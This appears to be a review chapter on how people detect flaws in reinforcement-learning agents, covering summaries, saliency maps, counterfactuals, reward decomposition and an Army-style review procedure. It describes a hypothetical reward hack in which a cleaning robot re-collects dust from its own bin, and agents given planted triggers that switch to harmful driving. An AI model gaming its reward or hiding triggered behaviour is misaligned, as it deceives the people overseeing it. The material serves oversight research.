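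This is a sensible way to show how an agent handles danger, but it can leave out a reward hack. Suppose a cleaning robot earns one point for every step in which it picks up dirt. It has learned to stay in a corner and earn a point every step by shaking dust out of its own bin and picking it up again. With a discount factor of 0.9, doing this forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The worst thing the robot can do in the corner is drive away, because it then earns nothing for two steps, one to leave and one to come back. Driving away is therefore worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, and the importance of being in the corner is 10 − 8.1 = 1.9.

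Now suppose every run begins at the top of a staircase, five steps from the corner. If the robot turns away from the stairs, it earns nothing for five steps and then starts its trick, so turning away is worth 0.9⁵ × 10 = 5.9. If it drives forward, it falls and the run ends with no points, so the importance of this situation is 5.9.

After ten runs of 100 steps each, the robot has spent 10 steps at the staircase and 950 in the corner. A summary limited to five short clips will show the staircase five times. The viewer will see a careful robot avoiding a fall, but not what it does in the corner, where it spends 95% of its time.

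The hack scores low because the robot can resume it at any moment, so one wrong action barely reduces the expected reward. The fault also affects which evidence the reviewer sees, because the Q-values come from training on the faulty reward function.

A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new situation only with the most similar one already in the summary. In this example it would keep a clip from the corner, because the corner would no longer be ranked against the staircase. But a two-second clip of a robot picking up dirt looks much like normal cleaning, and the viewer would still have to notice where the dirt came from.

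### Letting the reviewer ask for clips

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Avni and Amir, 2023) presents a tool that retrieves clips on request. A domain expert first lists simple conditions that are true or false at any moment, such as "in lane 1" or "behind another car" for an agent driving on a simulated motorway. The program labels every moment of the recorded driving with the conditions that hold. The viewer then uses drop-down menus to specify how a clip should begin and end, and what should change or stay the same in between. For example, a viewer could ask for clips that start in lane 1 behind another car and end in lane 4. The program translates the request into a formula about the order of events, then searches the recording forwards for the end of a match and backwards from there for its beginning.

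Forty lay people recruited online learned to use the menus fairly well. On four of six multiple-choice questions about matching requests to clips or descriptions, about 90% answered correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

A second experiment tested whether ASQ-IT helps people find a planted flaw. The researchers combined two driving agents. The first drove normally until a trigger, such as being in a certain lane beside another car. Then the second took over, and it either preferred the top lane or tried to hit other cars. The 13 participants had all taken at least one course in AI or machine learning, so they knew more about such agents than most domain experts would. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five could watch up to 40 clips from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, ordered by importance.

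In the easier task, participants chose the trigger from a list of four. All eight ASQ-IT users chose correctly by requesting clips of the triggers and watching what happened next. The HIGHLIGHTS viewers had to wait for a trigger to appear, and mostly chose the one they had seen most often. In the harder task, participants saw two clips of the agent going wrong, proposed a trigger of their own and then checked it. Five of the eight ASQ-IT users found the right trigger at some point, and four of them submitted it. Three of the five HIGHLIGHTS viewers rejected the right trigger in favour of a vaguer one.

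These groups are too small for the scores to mean much, but the participants' explanation for their trouble is believable. To check a suspicion, a reviewer needs to see situations that could disprove it, and a fixed set of clips may not include them. The ASQ-IT users also knew there was a fault. Someone reviewing the cleaning robot would first have to suspect the bin, and the list of conditions would have to include dust coming out of it.

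### Marking what the agent reacts to

Two agents can behave the same way for different reasons. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) deliberately made such a pair in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. They added a row of "hint pixels" that encoded a strong agent's move to the top of an Atari game screen. An agent trained to predict those moves learned to use the hints. A control agent had random pixels in the same place, so it had to learn from the ball and paddle. The two agents looked almost identical in replays.

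To tell such agents apart, Greydanus and colleagues used a *saliency map*, an image marking the parts of the input that most affected a decision. Their program blurs a small patch of the screen, runs the agent's network again and measures how much its preferences change:

S = ½ Σ (score for each action before blurring − score after blurring)²

Suppose the network scores "left" at 2 and "right" at 1, and blurring the ball swaps the two scores. Then S = ½(1 + 1) = 1 for the patch around the ball. If blurring an empty corner changes nothing, S = 0 there. The program repeats this across the screen and colours the patches where S is high.

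Greydanus and colleagues showed about thirty engineering students the agents with and without saliency maps, and report that the maps helped non-experts detect agents that were doing well for the wrong reasons. The flaw was unusually easy to see on the map because the hints were outside the playing area, where any colour was suspicious. When the map colours part of the game itself, the viewer has to guess what the colour means.

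The researchers also had to guess at the strategy of their own agent, which played the tennis-like game Pong and beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't return. From the replays, they thought the agent was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming for the top. The map showed that while the agent lined up this shot, its choice depended on little besides the position of its own paddle, and hardly at all on the ball. They concluded that it had learned a precise sequence of moves that worked because this opponent was completely predictable. This would be a serious weakness against any other opponent, and they had not discovered it by watching the game.

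It is unclear how often such readings are right. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence, and found that only three came with any further experiment. Some were impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

Atrey and colleagues tested a popular interpretation of saliency maps in Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Strong agents tend to dig a tunnel at one side so that the ball can bounce around behind the wall. A saliency map that is bright at the tunnel seems to show that the agent is aiming for it. The researchers mirrored the wall so that the tunnel was on the other side, and in another version they also mirrored the ball and paddle. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the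 bright area should have moved with the tunnel, but it did not.

Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to come up with hypotheses, which then need testing. This advice is awkward for domain experts, because testing a hypothesis involves rearranging the game and running the agent again, and they would usually need an engineer to do that.

### Changing the picture until the action changes

A *counterfactual explanation* is a changed situation in which the agent would have acted differently. For example, if an agent in a video game moves left but would have moved right if one of the aliens were missing, that alien presumably affected its choice. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) presents a system that draws these changed situations for Atari games.

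One network compresses the screen into 16 numbers and is penalised during training for keeping anything that would reveal the agent's next action. A second network learns to redraw the screen from those numbers and the agent's probabilities for each action. Since the numbers leave out whatever influenced the action, the second network must infer it from the probabilities. To produce a counterfactual, the program looks for a small shift in the agent's internal state that would make the agent prefer a different action. The second network then redraws the screen using the new probabilities. Ideally, only the objects that matter to the choice change.

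Olson and colleagues compared this with a simpler method that searches 25 million recorded frames instead of generating an image. It finds the frame where the agent's internal state was most similar to its state in the original but the agent acted differently. These nearest-neighbour images are real game screens, but they often differ from the original in many ways.

The test used two agents that played Space Invaders, in which a ship at the bottom of the screen shoots at descending aliens. The researchers had hidden the ship from one agent, so it had no information about the ship's position. They recruited 60 people at Oregon State University who were not experts in machine learning, about half of them undergraduates and the rest from the local community. Thirty saw the generated pictures and thirty saw the nearest-neighbour ones.

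Every participant played the game for five minutes and watched one complete game by each agent. They then said which agent had a malfunction and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. Next, they went through 20 screenshots with explanations, ten for each agent, and noted which objects the agent seemed to pay attention to. They saw a chart totaling their answers and then answered the original questions again.

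With the generated pictures, the number who identified the faulty agent rose from 17 of 30 (57%) to 27 (90%). With the nearest-neighbour pictures, it fell from 19 (63%) to 14 (47%), although a fall of that size could be due to chance (p = 0.14). The number who picked the wrong agent stayed at nine, while the number who said they couldn't tell rose from two to seven, so the poor explanations seem to have confused people more than they misled them.

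Naming the flaw was harder than identifying the faulty agent, and nobody managed it from the videos. After the explanations, 60% of those shown generated pictures correctly said that the agent couldn't see its ship, compared with 17% of those shown nearest-neighbour pictures. Guessing both answers would give 12.5%. Even in the group shown generated pictures, about a third of the people who identified the faulty agent didn't know what was wrong with it.

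The improvement is large, but the researchers had chosen the flaw because it was hard to see on video. They first tried hiding other things from agents. An agent that could see only half the screen played only in that half, and one that couldn't see bullets spent most of the game behind the barriers, so viewers would have noticed both flaws. Hiding the barriers made no difference because the agent learned where they were, and an agent that couldn't see the aliens never learned to play well. The researchers also made sure that the two remaining agents had nearly equal scores. The experiment therefore shows how much the pictures help when watching is almost useless, but not how much they would add for an ordinary flaw, which might be obvious from a minute of footage.

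The flaw also suited the method. The faulty agent couldn't see its ship, so moving the ship couldn't affect its action, and the ship stayed in the same place in all of that agent's pictures. Participants only had to notice which object never changed, and the chart helped them do it. An agent with a wrong goal sees everything, so its pictures wouldn't contain this clue.

The participants also couldn't have known that most pictures made by Olson's method were wrong about what the agent would have done, although they were right about which object it ignored. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, fed such pictures back into the agents to check whether they chose the action each picture was meant to produce. The normal Space Invaders agent did so only 18% of the time, the faulty one 17%, and three Pac-Man agents between 20% and 28%. Huber and colleagues' own method produced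 the intended action in 46% to 70% of cases.

Counterfactuals can also help when the agent is sound but its surroundings have changed. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulated robot that makes coffee from odd ingredients in a small grid world. A *world model* is a network that predicts what will happen after an action. The researchers trained one to work backwards and draw what the scene should have looked like for the robot to choose the right action. A viewer then looks for the difference between that picture and the real scene.

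They trained the robot in a world where nothing moved, then removed, moved or blocked an object and recorded the robot failing. The 70 participants, recruited online, had to pick the object and what had happened to it from two lists, with a 1 in 16 chance of guessing both. With the pictures, 64.9% of answers were right, compared with 26.5% from the video and snapshots alone. Participants did worst when the removed object wasn't needed for the recipe, with 27.0% of answers right with the pictures and 3.0% without them.

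In all four scenarios, the robot had the right goal but failed in a new situation. A picture of what the robot expected to find is well suited to diagnosing that kind of failure, and the researchers ensured that one of the four snapshots showed the moment it went off course. Participants who saw the pictures also reported more trust in the system, although they had watched it fail every time.

### Splitting the reward into parts

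*Reward decomposition* breaks the agent's expected return into the kinds of reward it comes from. If the reward function adds up several types of points, the agent can learn a separate value for each type c:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Suppose an agent in a war game values attacking a fort at 100 and attacking a tank at 85. These totals show only that it prefers the fort. Splitting them into parts might show that the agent expects 120 points from damage to the enemy and −20 from damage to its own side if it attacks the fort, compared with 90 and −5 if it attacks the tank. A viewer can then see that the agent accepts more damage to its own side in order to do more damage to the enemy.

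Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, showed values of this kind as bars to students at Oregon State University. They excluded computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. Of the 124 remaining participants, 97 had played at least ten hours of strategy games. The agent controlled a tank and, at each of 14 decision points, had to attack something in one of four areas of the map. Some participants saw saliency maps, some saw reward bars, some saw both, and a control group saw only the game. At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions.

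People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars gave significantly better descriptions than the control group. Reward bars seemed to help more than saliency maps, whose separate effect was not statistically significant at the 5% level. People with maps more often mentioned that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, and people with bars more often mentioned that it was maximising its score.

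The agent also had an unintended flaw. It predicted large penalties for damaging its own side, even for actions that attacked the enemy. During training it had sometimes acted at random, which included attacking friends, and the training method built those accidents into its predictions. The predictions remained after training, when the random actions had stopped. Its behaviour looked fine because it attacked friends only when it had no other option. Eight of the 124 participants pointed out the strange penalty predictions, and all eight had seen reward bars.

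Nobody had asked the participants to look for faults, so more of them might have noticed the flaw than mentioned it. Still, it is one of the few flaws in these experiments that ordinary training produced, and 116 people with plenty of time didn't report it.

Reward bars show the rewards an agent expects, which could help people detect reward hacking, but they include only the categories that a developer thought of. The cleaning robot would have a tall bar labelled "dirt picked up", which would look like good performance. A developer who had thought to count dust from the bin separately would probably have stopped rewarding it. Huber and colleagues point out that the method also requires a suitable reward function and an agent designed for it from the start. Developers therefore can't add the bars to a finished agent.

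### Guessing what the agent wants

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested how well users could work out an agent's goal, which is a different skill from telling a broken agent from a normal one. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game with dots to eat and ghosts to avoid. One got a point for each dot. Another got points for energy pills, which turn the ghosts blue and edible, and for eating the blue ghosts. A third got half a point for every step it stayed alive, and the fourth lost half a point for every step, so it learned to get itself killed.

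The participants were 100 people recruited online in North America and the UK who spoke English as a first language and had finished secondary school. Each saw a moment from a game with an explanation and chose which of the four goals the agent had, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. They did this four times with each of four kinds of explanation.

| What participants saw | Correct | Correct when "very confident" | Average rating for understanding (1 to 5) |
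|---|---|---|---|
| A clip of the agent from a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 60.3% | 3.56 |
| Text and a chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 35.5% | 3.01 |
| A description of the next action | 28.7% | 20.8% | 3.50 |
| A saliency map | 22.5% | 24.4% | 3.23 |

Only the clips beat guessing for all four goals. The reward charts did well for the agent whose goal was to die, at 50.5%, because it was the only one with negative rewards and participants could look for the minus sign. For the other three goals, the charts averaged about 30%. With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for every goal. Participants evidently expected an agent with a given goal to attend to certain parts of the screen, and the networks didn't match those expectations.

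Even with the clips, participants made many mistakes. When the agent was trying to lose a life, they answered correctly 45 times out of 100, but 28 times they said that it was after pills and ghosts, and 21 times that it was trying to survive. These agents sometimes pursued their goals badly, which may have made it harder to tell an agent that was trying to die from one that was playing poorly. A reviewer in a hospital or control room would face the same difficulty, though, because real agents also make mistakes.

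Participants' confidence did not reliably indicate whether they were right. With the clips, more confident answers were more often correct, except for five marked "very unconfident". The 48 "very confident" answers based on descriptions of the next action were correct less often than chance. Participants also rated those descriptions almost as highly as the clips for helping them understand the goal, although they were 24 percentage points less accurate with the descriptions.

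Knowing about AI or the game didn't help much. Towers and colleagues tried to predict each person's accuracy from their knowledge of AI, knowledge of Ms. Pac-Man, age, gender and education. Together, these accounted for 22% of the differences in accuracy between people, which is probably an overestimate because they fitted and tested the formula on the same 100 people.

The experiment had no group that just watched the agents play, so it can't show what any explanation adds to ordinary viewing. The most successful explanation was itself a video of the agent playing. Some participants said they found the explanations or the task confusing, and the experiment didn't check halfway through whether they were still paying attention. Better instructions might have raised the scores. But participants were also given a list of four goals that included the right one, an advantage no reviewer of a real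 agent has.

### Predicting an action, liking an explanation and spotting a wrong goal

Many earlier studies asked people to predict an agent's next action, assuming that anyone who can do so understands the agent. This test can be badly misleading when the aim is to find a wrong goal, because different goals often call for the same action. In Ms. Pac-Man, an agent whose goal is to eat dots and an agent whose goal is to survive will both run from a nearby ghost. Suppose the intended goal and the agent's actual goal call for the same action in 95 of 100 situations. A reviewer who believes that the agent has the intended goal will predict its action correctly in those 95 and feel that they understand it. Only the other five situations contain evidence of the wrong goal, and the reviewer may dismiss the unexpected actions there as ordinary mistakes.

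People can also describe an agent fairly well and still predict its choices badly. Anderson and colleagues' participants predicted each of the agent's 14 choices before seeing the explanation for it, and showed no sign of improving. At some decision points, every group did no better than guessing. At three others, the control group did best and the people with both kinds of explanation did worst, even though they had given the best descriptions of the agent. This was apparently because the control group applied a simple rule, such as "it attacks the weakest enemy", while the others tried to take into account all the information they had.

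An explanation can help people understand an agent without making them more satisfied. Huber and colleagues recruited 90 people online and analysed the answers of 81. Participants saw five important moments from each of three Pac-Man agents trained with different rewards, and were asked to pick the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy. Out of three possible points, people without counterfactual pictures scored 0.8 on average, those with Olson's pictures 1.18, and those with the newer ones 1.65. But the pictures didn't help participants choose which agent should play for them to survive longer or score more points. They didn't make participants more satisfied either, and people without them were significantly more satisfied than those with Olson's.

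The analysis by Huber and colleagues may make the newer pictures look better than they are. They excluded anyone who never looked at the counterfactuals. This rule removed seven of the 30 people in the group with the newer pictures, but it couldn't remove anyone from the control group, which had no counterfactuals to look at. If the rule removed careless people from only one group, that group's results would look better.

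Understanding a strategy didn't help people choose between agents, probably because they also needed to know which strategy works. Huber and colleagues note that people often assume a Pac-Man agent that survives longer will score more points, but one that takes risks to eat blue ghosts can score higher. Similarly, to spot a wrong goal, a reviewer has to work out what the agent is pursuing and then compare it with what the designers wanted. A professional should have an advantage in the second step.

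### From students and online workers to professionals

Results from lay participants probably underestimate how well professionals would spot faults that violate good practice in their field. After five minutes of practice, the Space Invaders participants knew nearly everything that a professional player could have used to find the hidden ship. But the doctors who reviewed the sepsis agent for intensive care knew things about vasopressors that a student could not have learned by watching the screen.

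There is less reason to expect professionals to be better at reading the explanations themselves. A cardiologist has no more experience than a student in interpreting a bright patch on a neural network's saliency map. Even training in machine learning may not do much to prevent misreadings, since the 46 claims Atrey and colleagues collected came from papers by machine-learning researchers. Years of practice could also make it easier for professionals to think of a plausible reason for whatever the map shows.

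*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) offers a little direct evidence from skilled players. Its eight participants, recruited through a graduate student mailing list, each had more than seven years' experience of strategy games. They watched agents play MicroRTS, a simplified war game in which players gather resources and build armies. The explanations were diagrams of how the number of one type of unit affected the number of another, such as more barracks leading to more archers. Experts chose which quantities to include, and a statistical model then estimated the links between them from recorded games.

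Participants answered multiple-choice questions about what would happen next. Those with the diagrams got 8 of 8 right. The comparison group, which could instead look back at earlier moments and see how much each feature had contributed, got 4 of 8. Trust ratings averaged above 4 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues call the results exploratory and say the study was too small for a proper statistical comparison. It also included no faulty agent, so it can't show whether the experts would have trusted a bad one just as much. One expert thought two arrows contradicted each other until the experimenter explained that they represented a trade-off, which suggests that skill at the game didn't make the diagrams self-explanatory.

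Some of the aids would also need rebuilding for professional work. Olson and colleagues' pictures and Greydanus and colleagues' saliency maps depend on objects on a screen that anyone can recognise, while the AI Clinician receives 48 numbers about a patient. A program could alter those numbers until the recommended dose changed, but the new numbers might describe a patient who couldn't exist. A doctor would have a good chance of noticing that. Researchers can avoid extrapolating from games by showing explanations to physicians who are deciding whether to stop an unsafe recommendation.

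These studies are limited more by how they measured success than by who took part. Olson and colleagues told participants that one of two agents was faulty, and Singh and colleagues told theirs that something had gone wrong. Because participants had to locate a problem but never decide whether there was one, the studies have no false-alarm rate. Olson and colleagues hope that people will use their pictures for acceptance tests before an agent goes into service, when a reviewer may see only one agent and must accept or reject it. Their 90% result doesn't show how many sound agents the same people would have rejected. Clips and pictures also leave reviewers to decide what to look at and in what order. A step-by-step review procedure, later tested on a strategy game, is meant to organise those choices.

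## A step-by-step review procedure for finding faults

People who review an agent without guidance tend to watch whatever is most exciting. Researchers at Oregon State University saw this in players of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which opponents gather resources, build bases and raise armies to attack each other. The researchers later adapted a US Army debriefing routine to make reviews more systematic, and tested whether it helped people find an agent's mistakes.

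### What players and commentators pay attention to

Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, showed 20 undergraduates a 16-minute recording of a match and told them that one player was an unfinished AI with some flaws. Both players were actually human professionals. The students had played StarCraft II for about 140 hours on average, and none studied computer science. They watched in pairs so the researchers could hear them talk, and they could pause, rewind and look up details of either army.

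Earlier research on other kinds of software had found that users mostly want to know why a system did something, but these students mostly asked each other what was going on. To check whether this was typical of the game, Dodge, Penney and colleagues (2017), in *How the Experts Do It*, studied professional commentary on tournament matches between human players. They sorted 1,024 explanations by 16 commentators according to the questions each explanation answered.

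| Question | Share of the students' 202 questions | Share of the commentators' explanations that answered it |
|---|---|---|
| What is happening, or what happened? | 73% | 58% |
| What could happen? | 8% | 37% |
| How should one play here? | 4% | 23% |
| How good was that move? | 4% | 11% |
| Why did the player do that? | 7% | 3% |
| Why didn't the player do something else? | 3% | 1% |

The commentators' column adds up to more than 100% because one explanation can answer several questions. Two pairs asked 140 of the students' 202 questions, but "what" questions made up 73% of the other pairs' questions too.

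Commentators may avoid "why" because they have little time to link an earlier event to the present one while the match carries on. The students could pause, yet about half of their "why" questions came up only when something surprised them. Asking "why" only when surprised is risky when reviewing an agent, because a normal-looking move made for a bad reason doesn't surprise anyone.

The students also overlooked events they considered important. Penney and colleagues asked them to write down every decision critical to the outcome. Eight of the ten pairs listed building new bases, which bring in more resources, but only one pair noted all eight bases that the players built. Fights, or armies that looked ready to fight, usually distracted them. Some pairs missed a new base 90 seconds into the match, when the game had only 13 objects. The pairs wrote almost nothing about scouting once the fighting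 began, although the players kept scouting.

Even the professionals had this problem. One pair of commentators missed the loss of a base because they were following a battle elsewhere, and they had to work out afterwards what had happened. The professionals normally saw the whole map, but 36 times they switched to what one player could see, usually to check what that player's scouts had discovered. This habit would be useful to anyone reviewing an agent, because a move that looks foolish to someone who sees everything can be sensible given what the player knew.

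Neither study measured how well people find faults, because neither included a faulty agent. But both suggest that a reviewer needs a way to keep looking at dull but important decisions and to ask "why" even when nothing seems wrong.

### Seven steps adapted from an Army debriefing

The US Army developed the After-Action Review in the mid-1970s for use after training exercises. A leader asks the soldiers what was supposed to happen, what did happen, why, and how they could do better. Hospitals and fire services have adopted versions of it. Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"*, adapted it for judging agents and called the result After-Action Review for AI. It has seven steps:

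1. A facilitator explains the task and how the review will work.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
3. The reviewer says what should happen next.
4. The reviewer watches the agent act and describes what happened.
5. The reviewer says why it happened, at first from the recording alone and then with the help of an explanation of the agent's decision.
6. The reviewer says what the agent should have done differently, and whether they would let it make such decisions for them.
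7. After repeating steps 3 to 6 for each decision under review, the reviewer sums up what went well and what went badly.

Step 3 makes reviewers commit to an opinion before they see the agent's choice and can invent a justification for it. Step 5 differs most from the original Army review, where the soldiers who made the decision are in the room and can give their reasons. An agent can't do this, so the reviewer gets a diagram of its calculations instead. The Army also reviews in groups, whereas here one person works alone, with nobody to point out what they missed.

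### How the agent plans a move

The researchers tried the procedure on Tug of War, a game they had built inside StarCraft II. Each player defends two bases, one in a top lane and one in a bottom lane. In every round, a player can buy buildings in one of the lanes, and each building then produces one soldier per round. The soldiers march towards the enemy base and fight without further orders. Of the three types of soldier, marines are strong against immortals, immortals against banelings, and banelings against marines. A player wins by destroying an enemy base. If all the bases survive 40 rounds, the player with the weakest base loses.

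The agent plans its purchases by looking two rounds ahead with neural networks that it has trained on earlier games. One network ranks the possible purchases so that the agent can ignore the unpromising ones. Another predicts what the board will look like after both players have bought something. The ranking network also estimates the agent's chance of winning from each predicted board. For a single round of planning, the value of a purchase a is

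value(a) = min over b of W(a, b)

where b is the enemy's purchase and W(a, b) is the estimated chance of winning after both. The agent assumes that the enemy will reply in the most damaging way, and picks the purchase with the highest value.

Suppose that banelings give a 70% chance of winning against one enemy reply and 60% against another, while marines give 90% and 50%. The agent buys banelings because their worst case is 60%, compared with 50% for marines. Now suppose the prediction network wrongly adds an immortal to the enemy's army in the second reply to banelings, and the estimate falls from 60% to 45%. The agent will buy marines instead. Either purchase would look reasonable to somebody watching the game, who would have to check the predictions to see that the agent chose marines because of an immortal that could not exist.

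### Reviewing one decision

*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) describes the main test of the procedure. The recording pauses at round 8, and the reviewer writes down a prediction of which lane the agent will build in and what it will buy. After watching the round, the reviewer writes what the agent did, why it probably did so, and what it should have done instead.

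A diagram of the agent's planning then opens, with the current board on the left. Branches to the right show five of the 20 purchases the agent considered: the two it ranked highest, one from the middle and the two it ranked lowest. Each branch shows the enemy's likely reply, the predicted board, another round of purchases, the board after that, and the estimated chance of winning.

On one branch, the enemy buys its only building for producing immortals. The next board shows two immortals in the bottom lane. This prediction is impossible because one building can produce only one soldier per round. The reviewer clicks on the board, labels the problem, marks it as definite or doubtful, and explains what is wrong, why, and what should change. The reviewer must finish one row of the diagram before starting another.

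To find this fault, the reviewer needs to know the rules, count, and compare that particular board with the purchase beside it. The reviewer doesn't need to know how a neural network arrived at two immortals.

Two small trials came before the main test. In the first, with 11 students who knew strategy games but had never taken an AI course, only one said the procedure was unhelpful. Several students, however, became sure they had recognised the agent's long-term plan. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) point out in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* that the diagram couldn't have shown such a plan, because the agent looked only two rounds ahead.

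The second trial had 22 students. Some saw the full diagram, and the others saw only the possible purchases and their estimated values. Those without predictions reported four problems, all disagreements about strategy, such as questioning why the agent hadn't spent all its money. Those with the full diagram reported nine, including predictions that turned out to be wrong. Nearly half of the students never opened any part of the diagram that wasn't already on the screen, so the choice of opening view largely determined what those students checked.

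### The experiment with 65 players

Participants in these trials liked the procedure, but all of them had used it, so Khanna and colleagues added a comparison group. They recruited 65 people who had at least ten hours' experience of real-time strategy games and had never taken a course in AI or machine learning. About two-thirds were students, and the median age was 24. The researchers assigned people by coin flip, 33 to the procedure and 32 to the comparison group. Both groups saw the same game, diagrams and ten faults, five at each of two decisions.

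The comparison group also did part of the procedure. They had the same tutorial, predicted the agent's next move and described what it did. But they did not have to say why it had acted that way or what it should change, they had no labels, and they could move around the diagram freely. The experiment tested these differences together, so it can't show which of them helped.

Each fault was worth two points, one for marking the right place and one for a full description, or half a point for a partial description. Reporting the same fault twice earned nothing extra. Recall is the share of the 20 available points that a person earned. Precision is the number of points earned divided by twice the number of reports submitted.

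| Average per person | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Precision | 17.9% | 11.6% |

The procedure group earned about three more points per person from about seven more reports. Taken as a separate batch, those additional reports would have a precision of about 22%, higher than either group's average. If the group had raised its recall just by reporting more of everything, its precision should have dropped, but it rose. The difference in recall is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). The difference in precision is less certain (p = 0.046) and was not statistically significant for either type of fault on its own.

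Khanna and colleagues also say that people using the procedure were "almost six times as likely" to find any particular fault. That number, 5.9, is an odds ratio:

odds ratio = [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₂ ÷ (1 − p₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group who found the fault. If 50% of one group and 15% of the other find it, the first group is a little over three times as likely to find it, but the odds ratio is 5.7. Recall in the experiment rose about threefold, which is a large improvement and a more natural way to describe it.

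Even with the procedure, people missed more than three-quarters of what there was to find. By this scoring, an engineer who followed up all 13 reports from an average reviewer would get a little over two faults' worth of correct information. Khanna and colleagues think the two-hour sessions were too short. The procedure group spent significantly longer on both decisions than the comparison group, although the groups' workload ratings didn't differ significantly. Some of the procedure group's advantage may therefore have come from the extra time.

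The low precision may be partly an artefact. The researchers credited only the ten faults on their list, but this agent made many other mistakes that a reviewer could have reported. People using the procedure also gave 70 labels to things they had decided were not a problem. The paper doesn't say whether these count as reports, but if they do, they lower the group's precision. Even the least productive member submitted nine reports, perhaps because the rule about finishing each row encouraged people to write something for every row.

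### How hard the faults were to see

All ten faults began as errors the agent made on its own. In early tests, people could hardly find some of them, so the researchers exaggerated nine. For the impossible immortals, they edited the predicted board to show two in neighbouring positions. On another board, they put 21 marines where there could have been at most four. Some edits did more than enlarge an error, such as one that changed a predicted win into a predicted loss.

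The researchers left one fault unexaggerated, a difference of one marine between boards that should have been identical, and nobody in the comparison group found it. One fault is too few to establish a pattern, and the researchers saw no sign that larger exaggerations were easier to find than smaller ones. Still, recall was mostly measured on faults that the researchers had deliberately made more visible, so an unmodified agent would probably be harder to review.

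Participants had other advantages. They knew from the start that the agent would lose, and their task was to find problems. The researchers had also cut the diagram down to a part that contained every fault. No participant had to decide whether an agent was good enough to use, and every diagram contained faults, so the experiment does not provide a false-alarm rate.

It also provides little evidence about expertise. The researchers invented Tug of War, so participants learned its rules in a 30-to-40-minute tutorial. Ten hours of playing similar games would have helped them follow the action, but they could spot most of the faults by checking the predictions against those rules. People whose labels mentioned counting, the game's objects or the agent's predictions tended to score higher. One person reported that the total was nine marines when the board showed only six. Checking predictions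 this way is closer to auditing accounts than to the judgement of an experienced doctor, who knows what usually happens to patients and not just what is impossible.

An agent with the wrong goal may not make any impossible predictions. The Tug of War agent got its reward for winning, which is what its designers wanted. The robot in the earlier example, by contrast, shakes dust out of its own bin and collects it again for points. If that robot planned ahead, it could predict the dust and the points perfectly, and a reviewer checking its predictions would find no errors.

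The procedure might catch this kind of fault at step 3, if the reviewer says that the robot should clean the rest of the room, or at step 6, when the reviewer decides whether to let it continue. But the 2022 experiment did not count such objections when scoring reviewers, and it left out the question about letting the agent decide. Its threefold improvement therefore applies to errors in the agent's predictions, not to errors in its goals.

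### Turning one fault into a search for others

Knowing how an agent works makes it easier to decide where to look. *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes how five of an agent's developers and designers spent about four hours searching its planning diagrams for flaws. They started with games the agent had lost and skipped the early rounds, when almost any purchase seemed equally good. They then looked at the moments just before the estimated chance of winning suddenly fell, and at decisions where that estimate varied sharply from one purchase to another.

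At one of these points, the agent predicted that a badly damaged base would recover some of its health, which the rules don't allow. The developers then wrote a short program that could check every board the agent had predicted for the same error. In four of six lost games, the agent had predicted a recovery at the decision just before its defeat.

Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Value*, developed this idea into a checklist method. The user writes a rule describing something that should never, or hardly ever, happen, and the program finds every prediction that breaks it. For a base that can't recover, the rule could be

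health after the round − health before the round > 5

with the 5 there to ignore trivial errors. Other rules apply to a single board, such as "no immortals without a building that produces them". There are also symmetry rules, which resemble counterfactual explanations in that the program changes the situation and runs the agent's networks again. If the top and bottom lanes swap places, for example, the predictions should swap too.

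The agent's developers applied the method to one game that the agent had lost. About a quarter of its predictions about the next board (26,540 of 103,520) had the enemy's top base recovering health, which is impossible. The agent still won 80% to 90% of its games against other agents, perhaps because most of these errors don't change which purchase it ranks highest. The count doesn't show that the errors caused the defeat.

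Another rule found 663 boards where the agent had immortals but no building to produce them, 611 of them at the last decision before it lost. The same check for banelings found only two such boards. The developers suspected that the agent had rarely bought immortals in training and so had seen too few examples. A player could have written both rules, but suggesting that explanation and a remedy required knowledge of the training.

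The researchers then gave the tool to seven graduate students who had taken a course in reinforcement learning but didn't know the game. After a half-hour tutorial, the students spent the rest of a two-hour session writing 126 rules. Of these, 98 followed from the rules of the game, 12 described things that are usually true, and 16 were wrong. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers counted correct rules, not the share of known faults that the students found. Comparing 98 out of 126 with the strategy players' 17.9% precision therefore can't show that training in AI makes people better reviewers.

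### From players to professionals

Khanna and colleagues had professional reviewers in mind, and their opening example is a test pilot deciding when to override an AI-powered aircraft. But their results come from people who play strategy games, and they call for studies with other tasks and groups. Professionals in hospitals and fire services may already know the Army-style debriefing, which would save some training. They would also need less of a tutorial on what an agent's predictions should look like.

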